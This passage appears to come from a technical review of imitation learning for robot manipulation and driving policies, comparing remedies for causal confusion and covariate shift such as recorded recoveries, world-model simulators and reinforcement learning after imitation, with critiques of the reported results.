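where $V$ measures how closely the run resembled successful ones and $t/T$ is the fraction of the run that has passed. If $V$ is 0.8, the rating is 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.1 at the halfway point. When the robot acts, the rating is always 1, which steers the policy towards the kind of action that had high ratings in training.

Liufu and colleagues report that success under disturbance rose from 20% to 75%, averaged over only two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with ten trials each. In each trial, a person once moved an object, blocked an arm or made the grip slip, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. The better policy had four times the original amount of recovery data, while the baseline had none. With the original amount, success under disturbance across all four real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.0%, and the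 first stage alone reached 37.5%.

In ten simulated tasks, a program held the gripper open for about a second just as it began to grasp. The success rate rose from 15.0% to 37.0% in clean scenes and from 15.4% to 43.0% in randomised ones. Every task score for the new method in this test is a multiple of 10%, which would be unlikely with the stated 50 trials per task.

The towel task had the most informative control experiments. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

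| Training data for folding a towel | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| With whole recordings of mistakes and repairs | 0% | Not tested |
| With the repairs only, as separate episodes | 40% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, no ratings | 20% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, with ratings | 70% | 70% |

Liufu and colleagues attribute the 0% success rate to causal confusion, because a policy trained on whole recordings may learn to treat the mistake as the trigger for the correction. This explanation fits poorly with their design, in which the policy sees only the current moment and so can't tell what happened earlier in the episode. A simpler explanation is that the policy learned to make the mistakes in its training data. Removing those mistakes only brought the success rate back to that of the policy trained on successful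 demonstrations.

The ratings made the largest difference, and the comparison with and without them used the same data and training budget. They add information about which actions are worth copying but don't change the camera images or instruction, so little of the gain on this task can come from removing a false cue.

The same study compared RePO-VLA with the offline part of RECAP, which also rates actions but gets its data from the policy's own ordinary runs. With 100 recovery recordings each, RECAP averaged 75% on the two tasks without disturbances and 60% with them, while RePO-VLA averaged 70% and 65%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that people can supply useful recoveries by creating the bad states themselves. Both methods still depend on the data containing the right kinds of failure, and Liufu and colleagues did not test some kinds, such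 as severe occlusion or misuse of a tool.

### Practice in a simulator built from recordings

A driving policy can act in a simulator instead of on the road. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of policy in three ways for the driver-assistance company comma.ai. The policy receives the last two seconds of camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. One version learned only from recordings, and the other two learned from their own driving in simulators built from recorded trips.

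One simulator shifts the recorded images to show the view from a new position, using the estimated distance to each point in the scene. The other is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement.

A planning network, rather than a human, supplies the correct actions for these runs, so the method is in effect DAgger with a learned expert. During training, the planning network also receives a short stretch of the recording from a few seconds later, which lets it plan a path from wherever the simulated car is back to where the human driver ended up. Goff and colleagues report that without this information about the future, the planning network doesn't steer back from a bad position.

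They tested the policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that none of them had trained in, with small offsets in the starting position.

| Test | Recordings only | Shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in the predicted path on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

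Of the three policies, the one with the lowest error on recordings drove worst. Comma.ai then released the other two in its driver-assistance software, where they steered for 48.1% and 52.5% of the distance that a group of 500 users drove over about two months. These figures measure how much people used the system, not how safe it was. A conventional program controlled the speed.

Steering back from an offset is a test of recovery, so the results support the covariate-shift view. They are weak evidence about copying because all three policies had the same two seconds of history.

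The simulators also introduced false cues. Shifted images contain distortions that grow with the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one, so a policy can use the distortions to infer how far it has drifted and which way to steer. Real camera images don't contain these distortions. Goff and colleagues limited the problem by adding noise to the image features, which restricted the features to about 700 bits of information.

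The world model had a different fault. In some examples, it turned a traffic light green to make the generated scene match the recorded future. A policy that learned speed control there might learn that lights turn green when it is about to drive through. The model in Ortega and colleagues' example made a similar mistake when it predicted a prize in whichever box it opened. In both cases, the recordings contain only what followed an informed choice.

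Researchers increasingly train driving policies inside world models. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) classes this as closed-loop training because the world model responds to each action as the environment would. It leaves detecting when imagined driving diverges from reality to future work. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy on 100,000 imagined episodes of three seconds each, then continues training it in CARLA. Codevilla and colleagues counted an inertia failure only when the car stood still for at least eight seconds. The imagined episodes are too short for that, so the CARLA stage may have to correct the fault.

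### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Gao and colleagues first trained a planner to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They then trained it with reinforcement learning by letting it drive in 3,968 scenes rebuilt in 3D from risky moments in dense traffic. A run ended with a penalty if the car hit a moving or stationary obstacle, or strayed too far from the human driver's path or heading. Between reinforcement learning updates, they kept training the planner on human data so that its driving would stay smooth and human-like. They tested it in 337 other rebuilt scenes.

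| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 22.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |

The best mixture collided in about 30 of 337 scenes (8.9%), compared with 77 for the same planner trained with imitation alone, a reduction of about 2.6-fold. Gao and colleagues claim a threefold reduction, but that is relative to VADv2, an earlier planner that several of them had helped to develop. They also appear to have chosen the mixture on the same scenes they used for the comparison, so the 8.9% is probably somewhat too low.

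They give causal confusion as one reason for using reinforcement learning. But the planner still receives the car's own state, and they did not test whether it relied on that less after the final stage. When they left out the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the collision rate was 23.8%, about the same as with imitation alone. The gain therefore depended on a collision penalty, which cloning doesn't have. The penalty may have made the planner rely more on the traffic and less on its own motion, or only made it more cautious.

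The other vehicles in these scenes repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the planner's car. If one of them hits it from behind, training pushes the planner to accelerate, although a real driver would often have braked. The planner may therefore learn habits that suit only the simulator.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to a driving policy, in scenarios that a world model generates from NAVSIM scenes. It reports better safety than the baseline with competitive progress. However, the experiment again measures how well the policy drives, not which inputs it uses.

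### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it has worked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the misleading input | A known nuisance variable that the task doesn't require | Simulated control; a real arm without its position reading | The policy uses another shortcut or loses information it needs |
| Search over masks | Separate variables, and a reward or an expert on call | MountainCar, Hopper and some Atari games | Each input mixes true causes with nuisance variables |
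| Train against copying | Knowledge that the previous action misleads | Simulated driving and walking | Other shortcuts remain, such as speed or elapsed time |
| Keep only a few past frames | A question for each task that identifies the key events | Four tasks with a real two-armed robot | Late or wrong detections; mistakes missing from the demonstrations |
| Add counterexamples | Knowledge of the cue, and new or edited data | Real arms with distracting objects or swapped cameras | Cues that nobody anticipated |
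| DAgger | An expert who labels every state, and a safe place to act | Kart racing and simulated bodies | The expert sees much more than the policy; small gains in some driving tests |
| Human takeover | An operator who watches each run | Simulated manipulation | Few examples that contradict copying |
| Recorded recoveries | Deliberate failures, repairs and ratings | A real two-armed robot, in small tests | The policy clones the mistakes; new kinds of failure |
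| Reweight recordings (ALICE) | A simulator, and an expert who sometimes visits every state | Theory only | States that the expert never visits |
| Simulator with a learned expert | Recorded trips and a realistic simulator | Lane keeping and lane changes | False cues in the generated images |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | A simulator and a reward | Rebuilt street scenes | Traffic that doesn't react; gaps in the reward |

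No controlled comparison has separated the gain from breaking a false cue from the gain from learning to recover. Such a comparison would involve training four policies on the same number of expert-labelled steps. Two would learn from the expert's runs and two from their own, and one policy in each pair would receive the suspect input. If learning from their own runs helped policies just as much without that input, the gain would come from recovery. An input swap like Lee's, before and after training, would show whether a policy still relied on the cue.

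Swamy and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training cloned and DAgger policies with and without history, but in one task the DAgger policies learned from about eight times as many runs. *RoboCopilot* matched the number of recordings but did not vary the policy's inputs. Gao and colleagues could run a version of the comparison by training their planner with and without the car's own state and testing each version before and after reinforcement learning.
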